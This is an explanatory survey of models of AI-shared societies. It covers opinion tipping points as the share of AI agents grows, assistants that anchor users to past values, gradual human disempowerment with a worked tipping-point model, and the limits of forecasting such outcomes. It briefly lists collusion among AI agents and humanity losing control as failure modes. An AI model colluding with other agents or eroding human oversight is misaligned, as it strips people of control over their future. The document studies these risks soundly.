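In *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, an early model of a society shared with AI, Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022) ask whether a slight increase in the share of AI agents can suddenly change the majority opinion. Each human or AI agent holds one of two opinions, counted as +1 and −1, on a question such as whether to operate on a patient. Everyone is in contact with everyone else. With only one type of agent, the average opinion m in a large population satisfies

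m = tanh(K·m² + J·m + h)

where J is the strength of influence between pairs, K is the strength of influence in groups of three, and h is a bias towards one side.

With J alone, this is the majority-following rule that De Marzo and colleagues found in language models. As J rises past 1, the population moves gradually from an even split toward agreement. With K alone, the population stays evenly split until K reaches about 2.016, then jumps to 97% support for one side.

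In the mixed version, each combination of humans and AI agents can have its own strength of influence. For some strengths, a very small change in the share of AI agents makes the average opinion jump. Suppose, for example, that the only influence is among AI agents in groups of three, with a strength of 8. Since the other two members must also be AI agents, the effective strength is 8 times the square of their share of the population, which is 1.92 at a share of 49% and 2.08 at 51%. Between those shares, support among AI agents jumps from 50% to 98%, and support in the whole population rises from 50% to 74%.

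The jump depends on strengths the researchers chose. When they made all the three-way strengths equal, the share of AI agents had no effect, since nothing then distinguished an AI agent from a person. They didn't fit the model to data, so it shows that a threshold is possible, but not whether a real hospital or social network is near one.

The model also ignores time, since its equation describes a population that has already settled. With K alone, an even split remains stable against small disturbances however strong K is. A large population that starts evenly split could therefore stay that way long after passing the threshold, so even a forecaster who knew the threshold exactly couldn't say when opinion would change.

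A later simulation study makes a broader claim with less support. The post *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* presents the study, *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, which simulates four types of artificial agent: cooperators, defectors, super-reciprocators and free riders. Sparse populations formed a strong consensus, while dense ones fragmented. Cooperation lasted only when a measure of resources was at least 6. The post concludes that the space for human judgment shrinks as AI systems become more aligned with one another, but none of the four types represents people. The simulation's alignment score also stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 under all conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp change from consensus to fragmentation.

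### Assistants that remember who people used to be

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They worry that an assistant fitted to its user's past values could keep those values from changing. Three quantities matter for each user: V, the user's current values; M, the assistant's picture of those values; and E, the values that would work best in current conditions. Each is a position in a space of values. At every step:

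- The assistant moves its picture a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values.
- The user moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture.
- The user also learns from experience, moving a fraction w of the way towards E.
- Contact with neighbours pulls the user towards their average, and small random changes occur.

If conditions drift at a constant speed v and everyone moves together, these rules give a simple average result. The picture lags behind the user by v/λ, and the user lags behind conditions by

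(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, the user lags by 0.1. With an assistant that updates slowly (λ = 0.05) and α at 0.2, the lag is 0.5. An assistant that updates ten times as fast (λ = 0.5) reduces the lag to 0.14.

The delay does not become permanent lock-in as long as λ is above zero. Users' values then change as fast as conditions do, and they catch up when conditions stop changing. In this example, if the assistant never updates, its users follow only a third of each change in conditions, and the gap keeps growing. Under these basic rules, the average changes smoothly with α and λ, and an aggregate equation predicts it without simulating individuals.

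The model also includes what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when its picture matches their values, whether or not those values suit current conditions. In the slow example, the user's values are 0.2 from the assistant's picture and 0.5 from the best values. If the model's formulas for use and benefit both have a sensitivity of 4, the user relies on the assistant 85% of the time, but the user's own values yield only 37% of the maximum benefit.

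The pull towards old values is an assumption of the model. The researchers cite evidence that AI can change people's opinions, including an experiment in which brief conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. But that chatbot moved people away from what they had believed. If assistants mostly have that effect, or help users learn about new conditions, they could speed up changes in values. A forecaster would have to measure the direction of the influence before using the model to predict lock-in.

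### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by AI systems. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income and the bargaining power that comes with it.

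A loss of human influence in one area could then cause losses in others. A state that raises most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose out to competitors that don't. People also have less reason to learn a skill that AI may soon take over, which can speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures could reinforce one another until the loss is effectively irreversible.

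They make this argument in words. Contucci and colleagues' earlier model has a related tipping point, the share of AI agents at which human opinion stops prevailing, but it has no economy or state. A small invented model shows what assumptions the full claim needs. Let h be the influence that people have over society, from 0 to 1, and let p be the pressure to replace them. Suppose that winning back lost influence takes both money and political power, and that both are proportional to h. Then

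dh/dt = h²(1 − h) − p·h.

As the pressure p rises slowly from zero, people's influence at first declines gradually, settling at 0.89 when p is 0.1, 0.72 when p is 0.2 and 0.6 when p is 0.24. When p exceeds 0.25, no positive level is stable, and influence falls to zero. The stable level drops abruptly, although influence may take a long time to reach zero. Reducing p afterwards may not reverse the fall. For example, cutting p back to 0.1 doesn't stop the decline if influence has already dropped below about 0.11.

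The tipping point arises because h is squared in the first term. If people need only money or only political power to recover, that term becomes h(1 − h) and influence settles at 1 − p, so it declines smoothly as pressure rises and recovers when pressure falls. Both versions contain feedback, so evidence that AI weakens workers and that weaker workers have less political influence doesn't establish that the loss is irreversible. That would also require recovery to become disproportionately harder as influence declines.

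People might keep their say in the economy by owning shares in AI companies or by voting for redistribution while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain rich in absolute terms, at least in a milder version of the scenario, but would still have less and less say in what the economy produces. People who notice the problem would need the state and culture to act together, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same companies would gain influence over both. A quantitative model would mainly have to estimate how quickly that influence grows compared with the public's response.

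### Mechanisms that a fuller model would need

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among advanced AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list factors that make them more likely. Several of these factors are missing from the aggregate models:

- **Selection.** Companies keep the agents that perform best and drop the others. If one type of agent spreads 10% a month faster than its rival, it grows from 1% of the population to half in four years, even if no agent changes its behaviour.
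- **Networks.** A model needs to include who deals with whom, since hubs can have outsized influence.
- **Commitments.** Rivals may prefer to slow down together but be unable to trust one another's promises. A planner has no such problem.
- **Agency of groups.** Many simple agents may together pursue a goal that none of them has individually.

To include the herding in Darius and colleagues' electricity scenario, a model would also need the correlation between agents' decisions. Modeling all of this would take far more data than exists for a whole society. A hybrid model would need less data because it represents individuals only where their interactions matter.

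### Can anyone simulate a society in advance?

*The need for multi-agent experiments* argues that modeling a whole society is worth trying because the agents people worry about are programs, which researchers can test directly and at scale. Economists have never been able to copy a population of workers and rerun it under another policy. With AI agents, researchers can do this for at least part of the society. In the naming game, researchers measured a model's responses once and then simulated 100,000 agents with little computation.

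Simulating richer behaviour takes much more computation. If each agent used tokens at the same rate as in Emergence AI's second set of towns, one 16-day run with a million agents would take about 700 trillion tokens, and estimating the probability of a rare disaster would take hundreds of runs. The simulation would also need to include people, whose responses are harder to copy than those of AI agents. Testing whether language models can stand in for people raises the same validation problems as the towns do.

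*Models of society are built on models of agents* (2026) raises two objections to forecasting the behavior of a whole society of AI agents. First, the outcomes of some systems can be found only by running them, because no calculation reaches the answer faster than the system itself. A simulation could still be useful if it ran faster than real time. Second, if small errors grow, the simulation would have to start from exactly the right state to get the details right.

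The other objection is that what counts as an agent may change. A company might run 1,000 copies of a model today and later let them share a memory and a budget. A forecaster must then decide whether they are one agent or 1,000, and the answer affects the range of outcomes. In the example of 1,000 trading agents whose decisions had a correlation of 0.1, their total varied as much as the total of about ten independent agents each trading 100 times as much. A simulation that fixes the list of agents at the start can't represent such mergers unless the modeller anticipates them.

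Defenders of forecasting can reply that bounds and averages may hold even when detailed predictions fail. In the song markets, for example, how concentrated success was could be predicted even when the winner could not. A bound can also be enough for planning. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly steps in training, it can't cut the total cost by more than half, whatever individual agents do.

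Averages can mislead near a tipping point, as they do for outbreaks that either die out or spread widely. If the pressure p in the invented model is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.26, the average final influence is 0.3, but the actual value is either 0.6 or zero. Bounds can also fail if they rest on a limit that new technology removes. The reply is therefore strongest for quantities with a fixed physical or logical limit, and weaker for public opinion or political power.

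Deployment can also change the conditions to which a forecaster fitted a model, according to a June 2026 paper on "solipsistic superintelligence". For example, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the return to research assumes steady growth, which they don't expect if AI starts to accelerate research. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Estimates made before such a change may be of little use for predicting what follows.

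People's reactions can also affect the outcome. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Less computing power would slow the feedback loop that had prompted some of the investment. Modellers can include known reactions. For example, *GATE* has an optional setting in which investors update their beliefs as they see what AI can do. New kinds of reaction are harder to include, especially if people respond to the forecast itself.

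Some society-wide forecasts are specific enough to score. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) whether the growth rate of the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.64 and 0.85 if it happens, and 0.04 and 0.006 if it doesn't. A single outcome provides little evidence of accuracy, but researchers could test the models more often if forecasters also predicted the models' inputs, such as how much each new AI system will add to research effort, and compared those predictions with measurements every few months.
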